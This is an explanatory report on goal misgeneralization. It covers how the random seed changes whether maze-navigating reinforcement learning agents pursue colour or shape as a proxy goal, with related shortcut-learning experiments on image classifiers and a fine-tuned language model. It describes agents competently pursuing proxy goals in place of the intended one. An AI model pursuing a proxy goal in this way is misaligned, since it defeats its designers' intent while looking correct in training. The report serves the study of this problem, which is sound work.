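# How the random seed of a training run affects which proxy goal an agent learns

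## What is a proxy goal, and what does the random seed change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that gives points, called reward, whenever something desirable happens, instead of specifying what to do in each situation. An algorithm then makes the actions that lead to reward more frequent. Agents can learn to play video games this way, using only the pixels on the screen as input. But if two features of the training environment always go together, an agent can collect every point by following either one, and nobody sees which one it follows until the two separate. Training also starts from random numbers and involves random choices along the way, all determined by a single number called the random seed. So running the same procedure with two different seeds could in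 principle produce two agents with the same score but different habits.

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (in a game, the current picture), takes an action and moves to a new state, sometimes receiving a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action the agent could take in every state. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone describe the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

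In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs action probabilities. The numbers it multiplies by to do this are its weights. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have 4.8 million of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the agent moves more or less at random. After each batch of experience, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. No one writes a goal into the network, so people infer the agent's goal afterwards from where it goes.

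### A yellow line, then a gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates each level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), who worked from the same code, describe the rules in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Its only reward is +10 for reaching the line, and the episode ends when it does so or after 500 steps. The layout, the background, the position of the line and the size of the maze (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25) all vary. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps over 100,000 levels. They used a discount of 0.999 per step, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth about nine tenths of an immediate one, so the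 agent does better by taking a shorter route.

The line could be anywhere, so the agent could not rely on a fixed route or a particular corner. It had to recognise the target by its appearance, and the target was always both yellow and a line.

The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with no yellow line, only a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, each in a random place. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the route to the gem ran through the red line.

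Whether this counts as a failure depends on the intended goal, which is the one the designer wants the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training because it coincided with the intended one there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the best behaviour under a proxy goal as similar to the best behaviour under the intended goal in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones. The same training mazes are compatible with either goal being the intended one. If the designer wanted the agent to go to lines, "go to the yellow thing" is a proxy, but if the designer wanted it to go to yellow things, "go to the line" is the proxy.

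Suppose the designer did want lines. Then the agent's trip to the gem is an instance of goal misgeneralization, which in the definition of Langosco and colleagues has two parts. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and yet the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than an aimless policy does. The second part separates the phenomenon from plain incompetence, and it has a mathematical form. Take the path τ that the agent walked. For every goal R it might have had, work out how likely an agent with that goal would be to walk that path, and average over the goals, weighting each by its prior plausibility η(R):

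p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

The same calculation for "devices", policies that map each observation to an action without pursuing a goal, gives p_device(τ). The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average over the paths.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path was goal-directed if it led straight to the goal's old position, ignoring the new one. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random and made progress only if it happened to cross a memorised route. This is a modest check because the researchers wrote the rules that generated the paths. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the yellow-line maze, they used a simpler argument that "go to the yellow object" is a plausible goal that fits what the agent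 did, though they acknowledge that other goals might fit too.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it there. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. They state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. This report likewise uses "goal" to describe a pattern in the agent's behaviour, which leaves open what, if anything, inside the network's weights corresponds to "yellow".

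### Why equal scores can hide different goals

A problem is underspecified when many different solutions solve it equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, (10, 0), (5, 5) and (2, 8) all satisfy x + y = 10, so the equation alone gives no reason to prefer one. A training procedure is underspecified when many different settings of the weights do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

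The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold some data back and test on it, which catches a network that has merely memorised its examples. This test does not distinguish a colour-follower from a line-follower in the yellow-line maze, because the held-back mazes are of the same kind as the training mazes, with yellow lines in them. Both agents take the shortest route to the target and collect the 10 points.

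Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. With V(π; θ) for the expected reward of policy π in level θ, the condition is

argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_intended(π; θ)

Training in such a level never discourages a policy from pursuing the proxy as well as possible, because a policy that does so already earns the maximum reward. Every training maze with a yellow line is a level of this type, whichever of the two goals the designer intended, so training on a hundred thousand more of them would not teach the agent to abandon the proxy.

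Including a few training levels where the two goals differ may not help either. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals require different behavior in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training does not reach the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no bigger than ε, it may return the agent that pursues the proxy. If the goals differ in one level in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 0.001, which would be very hard to notice on a learning curve.

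This result shows only what is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which policy training finds. In practice, rare counterexamples can have a larger effect than the bound suggests. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran to the end without collecting it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

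When the reward fits more than one goal, which goal an agent learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because the proxy uses features that the network favours or because pursuing it is rewarded more often along the way. The second reason cannot apply in the yellow-line maze, where both goals give their reward at the same moment. If agents there follow colour, the cause is probably how the network processes colour and shape. Networks do not always favour colour, though. Brown and Young, who trained each agent with a single seed, found that shape tended to drive the choice more than colour did in their mazes.

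Which proxy goal an agent learns also depends partly on chance. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of the weights that both perform well in training but differ at test. They say the result depends on the inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights.

### What the seed sets, and what it leaves loose

A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. A reinforcement learning run uses that sequence for several different purposes, and Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect of each separately. They gave each source of randomness its own seed, then trained five agents per source on the Atari game Breakout, varying that source's seed and keeping the others fixed. The right-hand column of the table gives the standard deviation of the final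 score across the five agents, as a percentage of the mean.

| Source of randomness | What it decides | Does a seed fix it? | Spread in Nagarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Where in the space of possible networks training begins | Yes | 43.6% |
| Environment | Which levels appear, or how the game responds | Yes | 37.7% |
| Action sampling | Which move the agent makes when several have some probability | Yes | 16.9% |
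| Minibatches | Which pieces of past experience go into each update | Yes | 6.7% |
| Graphics processor (GPU) arithmetic | Tiny numerical differences in each calculation | No, only an on/off switch | 12.4% |

The ranking is not very reliable, because each row covers only five agents and the environment row comes from a harder version of the game with much lower scores. The table also measures how well the agents played, not which goal they pursued. It does show that each source alone can make runs diverge. With every source controlled, all five agents followed exactly the same learning curve.

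In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, a single seed determines both the starting weights and the training levels. Some networks have other sources of randomness that a seed also controls, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Reinforcement learning runs are especially prone to diverge because the agent generates its own training data. One different move leads to a different position, so the agent gathers different experience, receives a different update, and then makes more different moves. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and it explains how nondeterministic GPU arithmetic could produce a 12% spread even with every seed fixed.

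The sensitivity does not depend on that loop. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) studied networks that sort images into ten categories using fixed training data. They trained a network twice, and the only difference was that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent (in their example, a change in the tenth decimal place). After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points, though both ended at about 90%. Over many runs, this one-bit change caused roughly as much variation between the final networks as a new set of starting weights.

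Their experiments also show how differently networks with similar accuracy can behave. Across 100 runs that varied only in starting weights, accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.23 percentage points, but two of those networks, picked at random, gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images.

A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same network. The GPU library that Summers and Dinneen used has no seed, though users can force it to be repeatable, which reduces its speed by about 15%. The machine can matter too. Nagarajan and colleagues ran one fully deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs and software, and got two different learning curves. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that several GPU models generated identical lists of random numbers from the same seed up to a length of 40,960, beyond which an older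 model's list differed. With enough care, the researchers could still replicate training runs across three types of GPU. When studying learned goals, it is probably best to treat the seed as a convenient stand-in for all this small variation. Fixing the seed selects one of the outcomes the training recipe can produce, but doesn't make it more likely to be the intended one.

Given this, Langosco and colleagues report something rather surprising about the behaviours in their experiments, which include running to the end of the level in CoinRun and choosing the gem: "This behavior is consistent across multiple random seeds for training." The sentence does not say how many seeds. The 89% appears to be a share of test mazes, so it measures how consistently an agent chose the gem across mazes, not how consistently the training recipe produces agents that choose it. D'Amour and colleagues argue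 that identically trained models should all show the same defect when the training data favour the wrong feature, but should differ from one another when the data do not determine which feature to use. The yellow-line mazes do not determine this, yet the agents agreed. Perhaps the network's bias towards colour is strong enough to override the effect of the seed, or perhaps there were too few seeds to catch the exceptions. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, they found that changing the seed could be enough to switch an agent's preference from colour to shape.

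## Do agents trained identically except for the seed learn different goals?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the yellow-gem result and tested their agents on over 10 million episodes. Their results suggest another reason why the agents of Langosco and colleagues agreed regardless of training seed. Those agents may have differed in a way that a choice between a red line and a yellow gem did little to reveal.

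### Why they rebuilt the maze

The researchers started from the original code and settings, and the first problem was the image. A person watching the game sees a 512 by 512 pixel image, but the program shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the network. In the largest mazes, each square then covers only two or three pixels in each direction. The researchers inspected 100 randomly chosen levels and found that shrinking completely erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%. Objects that remained visible took up one to four coloured pixels.

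An agent can't head for a red line that is missing from its input, so the original preference for the gem partly reflects which object the agent could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the result "relatively weak" for this reason. They add that the agent might have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, that would help it reach a goal it couldn't see. Two smaller flaws were that the gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades, and that the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

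Their replacement maze always measures 5 by 5 squares. They drew a new line and a new gem in eight pure colours. A digital image stores the amounts of red, green and blue light in each pixel as three numbers, called channels. In a pure colour, each number is either 0 or the maximum, 255, so yellow is red and green at full strength with no blue. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and in the tests they let either object end the episode.

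A training run in this maze took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, mainly because the agent needed less experience. Training a thousand agents on one processor would therefore take about a month instead of about four and a half years.

The first agent trained to reach a yellow line in the new maze still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although the simplification could easily have removed the effect.

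### Measuring what an agent goes for

Each experiment used 100 agents, trained for 10 million steps each and identical except for the seed. Every agent was then tested on the same 1,000 held-out levels to measure its competence and its choice of object.

Capability is the average number of steps before the episode ends. A trained agent takes about 4 steps. An agent moving at random takes about 96, because the maze is small enough that it usually reaches an object well before the 500-step limit. The average can be misleading when an agent succeeds in only some levels. An agent that reaches an object in 4 steps in 60% of the levels and gets stuck for all 500 steps in the rest averages about 200 steps, which is worse than random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this rarely happened. They also found agents that averaged 38 steps in a maze with no visible object, and they don't know how those agents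 did it. Presumably some agents explore efficiently even without a target, so an intermediate score doesn't prove that the agent has recognised anything.

An agent's preference for an object is the share of levels in which it reaches that object before the other one. An agent heading for one object may step on the other along the way, so the researchers measured how often this happens. They put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore count a score of 80% as full preference.

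The scores in between need some interpretation. Suppose the agent heads for the gem in a fraction q of the levels and for the line in the rest, and one time in five crosses the wrong object first. Then

share of levels where it reaches the gem first = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A score of 50% means the agent heads for each object equally often, and a score of 65% means it heads for the gem three quarters of the time. Over 1,000 levels, chance shifts a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), so a 20-point difference between two agents is almost certainly not due to chance.

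An agent that scores 50% might treat the two objects alike and go to whichever is nearer, or it might go for the gem in some levels and the line in others because of some detail of the level. Dorn, Alex and Krueger describe something like the second pattern in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, a workshop poster from the same year. They found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and they tried to explain the "often inexplicable" choice between goals by subtle features of the environment. An average over 1,000 levels would hide this kind of switching.

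### One hundred agents, three coloured lines

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, while several stayed competent but had no preference. These results roughly match what Langosco and colleagues saw, with a few exceptions that would be easy to miss with only a handful of seeds.

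Then they replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same 100 agents. Most were still competent, but many now went for the green line, while others kept going for the yellow gem. The researchers name each agent after its seed. Agent-3016 preferred the green line and Agent-3472 preferred the gem, though both were fully capable and had been trained the same way except for the seed.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the seed can change what an agent pursues. It also suggests why the earlier result looked so consistent. If the original test had used a green line, agents trained with different seeds might well have differed there too, but this is uncertain because the original mazes were larger and often hid the line.

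With a blue line, the agents went for the gem, but some lost capability. This is odd because the gem was still there and was the same yellow as their training target. The blue line seems to have disrupted their navigation without attracting them.

### Finding yellow through red or through green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how the network receives the picture, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. People aren't consciously aware of the red and green parts of a yellow object, but the network receives them separately. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either one or both. They call the choice arbitrary because every option earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over another.

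To make this easier to see, they trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds. Black is zero in every channel, so an object is absent from any channel its colour doesn't use. The table, derived from the pixel values, lists which objects are present in each channel.

| Test | Present in the red channel | Present in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
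| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel detects only the gem when offered a red line and a yellow gem. It goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that went for the green line relied on the green channel, and that those that went for the gem relied on the red channel, where the green line is absent.

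The channel alone doesn't quite explain a preference for the green line, though. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in shape, so an agent that looked only for brightness there would pick the nearer one and score about 50%. To prefer the line, it must also respond to shape, or to the red light that the gem gives off and the line doesn't. Shape may therefore matter after all, by deciding between objects the agent can detect equally well. The channel, and so the seed, determines which objects those are.

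The tests on black backgrounds mostly fit this account. In the textured mazes, the red line drew far fewer agents away from the gem than the green line did. The researchers suspected that the textures caused this, because they favour some channels over others and so make an object easier to detect in some channels. With black backgrounds, the red and green results were much more alike. With plain grey backgrounds, the difference also disappeared, although more of those agents lost capability.

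They also tested the 100 black-background agents on a red line against a green line, which have the same shape but no colour channel in common. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line had lost some capability, while those that preferred the green line had not. The researchers guess that the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent caused this difference.

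If the colour channel an agent uses explains its choice between line and gem, its choice between a red and a green line should predict that choice. An agent that favours green over red is probably using the green channel, where the red line is absent, so it should prefer the yellow gem to the red line. An agent that favours red detects both the red line and the gem, so it should go for the line more often, and an observer would conclude that it follows shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a linear regression to the two preferences of the 100 agents and got an R-squared of 0.56, meaning that one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.75).

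The researchers call this relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. It supports their view that much of the apparent preference for shape comes from the choice of channel, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, far more than sampling error from using 1,000 test levels could produce.

Agent-8894 is one of the exceptions. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Its preference for green suggests that it relies on the green channel, but only the gem appears in that channel, so it should have chosen the gem over the red line. The researchers speculate that it learned to detect the line shape and also favours green, though less strongly than it favours lines. If they are right, Agent-8894 differs from the other agents in following shape over colour, which is the difference the researchers originally set out to find.

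### 512 agents and a white line

After noticing several such oddities, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger group of agents to look for more. They chose a white line on a black background as the target, because white appears in all three color channels and so allows more ways of solving the task. They trained 512 agents, again varying only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Each agent got a preference score and a capability score for each pair, 22 scores in all. The researchers searched these scores with clustering and outlier-detection tools, and by sorting.

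Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The training target was a white line, so the gem matches its colour but not its shape, while the yellow line matches its shape and two of its three colour channels.

Other agents were strange in different ways. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but it strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two of the white lines it had learned to reach.

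The researchers searched for unusual agents in a table of 11,264 numbers, and a search that large would find some by chance. Even if all 512 agents had been indifferent between the two objects in every pair, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would have flagged about 280 of the 5,632 preference scores as significant. Agent-6406 is probably an example of a chance result. It had a circular preference, slightly preferring cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. These preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attributed the circle to chance. An agent with no preference among three colours would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes of the three pairwise comparisons are circular.

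Agent-439 is harder to dismiss. Its score of 80% is about 19 standard errors from 50%, too far to be a fluke even among a few thousand scores, so its behaviour is almost certainly real. The frequency of such agents is much less certain. The researchers describe outliers "on a scale of 1 in 500", but any agent that is unique among 512 is automatically one in 512. The oddest of 5,000 agents would have been one in 5,000, and testing more pairs of objects would have given agents more ways to be odd.

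Training again with seed 439 might not produce the same agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report no repeat runs with the same seed, and graphics processors can make two runs diverge even when the seed is fixed.

### The cases that colour channels do not explain

The result that fits the channel explanation least well is in the paper's appendix. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one color channel, so the seed could not affect which channel an agent learned to detect, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went for each. The researchers write that they do not know how to explain this.

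In the red channel, the yellow line and the red gem differ only in shape, so agents that used only that channel should not have split into two groups like this. The yellow line also appears in the green channel. The agents that went for the gem may have avoided the unfamiliar green, while the others may have ignored it and followed the shape.

There is some evidence that these agents avoid unfamiliar colours. When the researchers offered them a red line and a blue or green one, the agents reached the red line first more than 80% of the time. An agent that simply heads for red should reach it first in only about 80% of levels, because it crosses the other line by accident in the rest. A higher rate suggests that the agent walks around the other line. The researchers think the agents may treat blue and green lines as walls. If only some seeds produced agents that treat yellow lines as walls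 too, that would explain the split, but nobody has tested this.

Agent-1983 fits even less well. Like the others in this group, it learned to reach a red line, but it also competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one, even though it had never been rewarded for reaching blue objects.

Colour channels probably explain a good part of the yellow-line results but not much of the red-line ones. The paper's abstract attributes the behaviour to colour channels without qualification, but its conclusion attributes only part of it to them, which fits the evidence better.

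It is also unclear whether the starting weights or the training levels made the difference, because the seed set both. The researchers loosely compare the weights to a person's genes and the levels to their upbringing, and comparing agents that differ in both can't show which one mattered. An agent might come to rely on the green channel because its starting weights happened to respond slightly more to green, or because its early mazes happened to make green more useful. Training agents on every combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten sets of levels would help to separate the two, and would take the same number of runs, 100. The outcome depends on the seed either way, but the answer would be very important to anyone who wanted to control the outcome.

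Most of the differences between these agents do seem to come from what each can detect, so a sceptic could also say that they all have the same goal and differ only in what they can see. An agent that uses the green channel would still be trying to reach its target, but would miss the red line as a colour-blind person might. Under the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization that Ramanauskas and Şimşek use, however, it doesn't matter why an agent reliably walks to a gem when the designer wanted lines. The sceptic's view also does not easily explain the red-line agents, which had all learned to find a target that appears in a single channel but still divided between colour and shape.

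The researchers say that the simple maze is a limitation because it might not be diverse enough for the agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They would expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape, even if these agents did not. They also point out that real images rarely contain pure colours confined to one or two channels. Without pure colours, agents might not divide neatly into red-channel and green-channel groups.

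However, the split between seeds doesn't depend entirely on the simplest version of the maze. Agents with different seeds first learned different targets in mazes with textured backgrounds, where only the objects were pure colours. Results from a 5 by 5 maze can't show whether the same would happen with natural photographs or in a large three-dimensional world.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

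A limited search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no direct replication. Most later work on goal misgeneralization instead uses seeds to check that an average result is reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, report the mean over several seeds with one standard error. They also score their agents under the proxy goal, which shows whether an agent that earns little of the intended reward is still competently pursuing another goal.

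A mean is the right summary for their question of whether a training method reduces misgeneralization, but it can hide a split like the one in the maze. If 50 of 100 agents reach the gem first 80% of the time and the other 50 do so 20% of the time, the mean is 50%, the same as for 100 indifferent agents. Only the standard error differs, at 3 points instead of about 0.2, and it does not show that the agents fall into two groups.

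The closest follow-up is by Brown and Young, who also tested colour against shape in mazes. Their agents learned to reach crosses, diamonds, pluses or rings in black, red or blue, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. They used a different network and trained each agent for 3 million steps per stage. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

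Each agent's choices fit a ranking of the objects fairly well. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, then tested the scores on choices they had not used to calculate them. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object about 90% of the time. They would predict less well if circular preferences like Agent-6406's were common.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but the stronger feature depended on the particular object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A model fitted to all 298 agents gave a cross a strength of 8.9, blue 4.8, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6, where a higher number means that training on the feature has more influence on later choices.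 Asking whether agents prefer colour or shape therefore seems too coarse, since some colours were stronger than some shapes.

This may partly explain why the two studies disagree about which cue dominates. Red and blue each use one channel in Brown and Young's mazes, so their agents did not have to choose between two equally good channels, as agents do with a yellow line. The studies also used different networks and shapes, and no experiment has changed these one at a time.

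Brown and Young list training each agent with only one seed as a limitation. They argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds, because the same feature appears in the training of many agents. This is a fair argument for their general finding about shape, since one unlucky seed would hardly change an average over dozens of agents, but it doesn't establish how much an individual result depends on the seed. They did not train a second agent on red diamonds to check whether it would also pursue red.

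## When two cues predict the label equally well, is the choice random or biased?

In most controlled experiments, the choice between equally good cues is biased, even though the maze agents might suggest that it is more or less random. When researchers build training sets in which several cues all give the right answer, networks trained with different seeds usually rely on the same one. Most of these networks are image classifiers, which learn to assign each image to a category, called its label. They don't move around or collect reward, but as with the maze agents, the training data don't determine which cue to use.

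In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) drew three classes of black-and-white images, each 30 by 30 pixels. Every image contained two cues of 27 pixels each. One was a scatter of dots, spread evenly or bunched in the centre or the corners, depending on the class. The other was three small symbols, of which one, two or three were plus signs and the rest crosses.

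A network with 100 hidden neurons could learn either cue by itself, scoring 99.25% when the images contained only dots and 100% when they contained only symbols. When trained on images with both cues, it scored 96.17% on dots alone but 33.26% on symbols alone, about what guessing among three classes would give. It had learned nothing useful about the symbols, although they were slightly easier to learn by themselves.

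These scores are means over five runs, but the seeds can't have differed much. A single network that scored 85% on the symbols would have raised the mean above 40%, so all five must have relied on the dots.

The dots were also much quicker to learn. On images with only one cue, the networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots and about 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the training images dots from the wrong class, so the dots no longer predicted every label. The network now learned both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on dots alone. So it could learn the symbols from images that contained both cues, but did so only when the dots could not predict every training label.

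### Four cues that always agree

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues designed a more general version of this test in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They used simple drawings of a square, an ellipse or a triangle on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation can vary independently. For training, they kept only the images in which all four cues pointed to the same label. They call these images a diagonal training set because they lie on the diagonal of a grid of every combination, with colours along one side and shapes along the other.

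The images off the diagonal show which cue the network uses. Suppose the small objects in training were always class 1, the triangles class 2 and the blue objects class 3. A small blue triangle then has no correct class. The network is using size if it outputs class 1, shape if it outputs class 2 and colour if it outputs class 3. This is called a cue-conflict test because cues that always agreed in training now point to different classes.

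To turn the answers into a score, Scimeca and colleagues label the whole grid according to one cue at a time and measure how often the network agrees. They call this the unbiased accuracy for that cue. With K cues that each take L values, the unbiased accuracy of a network f for cue k is

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) · Σ Pr[ f(X_{i₁,…,i_K}) = i_k ]

Here X_{i₁,…,i_K} is an image in which the first cue has value i₁, the second has value i₂, and so on. The sum runs over all L^K combinations.

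Take two cues, colour and shape, with three classes, and a network that looks only at colour. The table shows its answers.

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Colour 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A network that answers only by colour matches the colour in all nine cells, so its unbiased accuracy for colour is 100%. It matches the shape only in the three diagonal cells, so its unbiased accuracy for shape is 3/9, or 33.3%. With four cues there are 81 cells, and its answer matches the shape in 27 of them, which is again 33.3%. No network can score 100% on two cues, because the cues require different answers off the diagonal.

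Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different networks on these drawings: a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a Vision Transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% on everything else, as a network that used only colour would. ResNet-20 also responded to size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of useful cues, size ranked first and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

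They ran each experiment 10 times with new starting weights, and the results barely changed. But ten runs can't rule out rare exceptions. If one seed in ten produced a network that followed shape, ten runs would include no such network about 35% of the time. A one-in-500 exception, like those Ramanauskas and Şimşek found among their maze agents, would almost certainly go unnoticed.

Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. Scimeca and colleagues chose training photographs in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order held across runs even for the feed-forward network, whose scores varied a little more. But none of the three cues fully explained how the networks scored 100% on the diagonal images. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled, which a cue-conflict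 test can't detect because it covers only the cues its designer included.

Some language-model results also repeat across seeds. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which an artificial marker always pointed to the right answer. When they then put the marker on a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 63.3%, 59.3% and 63.0% of the time in three runs with different seeds. These rates are high partly because the model tended to choose the first option regardless of the marker. When the marked answer was not the first option, the model chose it 52–58% of the time.

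### How hard is each cue to learn?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by how complicated each cue is. The theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this in general, so as a substitute they trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths to recognise each cue separately, and recorded how many weights a network needed to get its training error below 1%.

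| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The difficulty estimates rank the cues in the same order as the networks' preferences. The estimate for orientation is only a lower limit because no network tested fully learned that cue. The match is suggestive, but with only four cues, a random ranking would agree completely one time in 24. The estimates also come only from ResNets, and a cue's difficulty may be different for a transformer.

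*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found a similar order by a different method. Each image contained one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of images in which two of the three features always predicted the label. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from the network's internal activity. A feature is "decodable" if the classifier succeeds.

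When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, and shape was much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more decodable. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen could have predicted which features their trained networks would rely on by examining the networks before training. With random weights, colour was already the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. They suggest examining an untrained network as a way to predict, with little compute, which features it might use.

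Decodability measures what information is present inside a network, which may differ from what determines its answers. More importantly for the effect of the seed, Hermann and Lampinen fixed the starting weights across their vision experiments, so we can't tell from these results whether different starting weights would have changed the order. Scimeca and colleagues partly fill this gap by using 10 initialisations, at least for colour against shape.

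In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured directly which cue a network used when one was more reliable than the other. The input was a list of 32 zeros and ones containing an easy cue, which a single layer could extract, and a hard cue, which required an exclusive-or (checking whether exactly one of two values is 1). The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but the network was biased enough toward the easy cue to rely on it even when that cue was right only 80% of the time.

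Across runs, networks that had learned the easy cue also had much more similar internal activity than networks that had learned the hard one. One likely reason is that simple units can compute an exclusive-or, the hard cue, in several ways. The seed can therefore affect how a network computes a cue even when every run uses the same cue.

### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that determine which cue a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. In the diagonal training set of Scimeca and colleagues, all four cues predict the label perfectly, so predictivity cannot explain the preference for colour, and availability is the obvious candidate.

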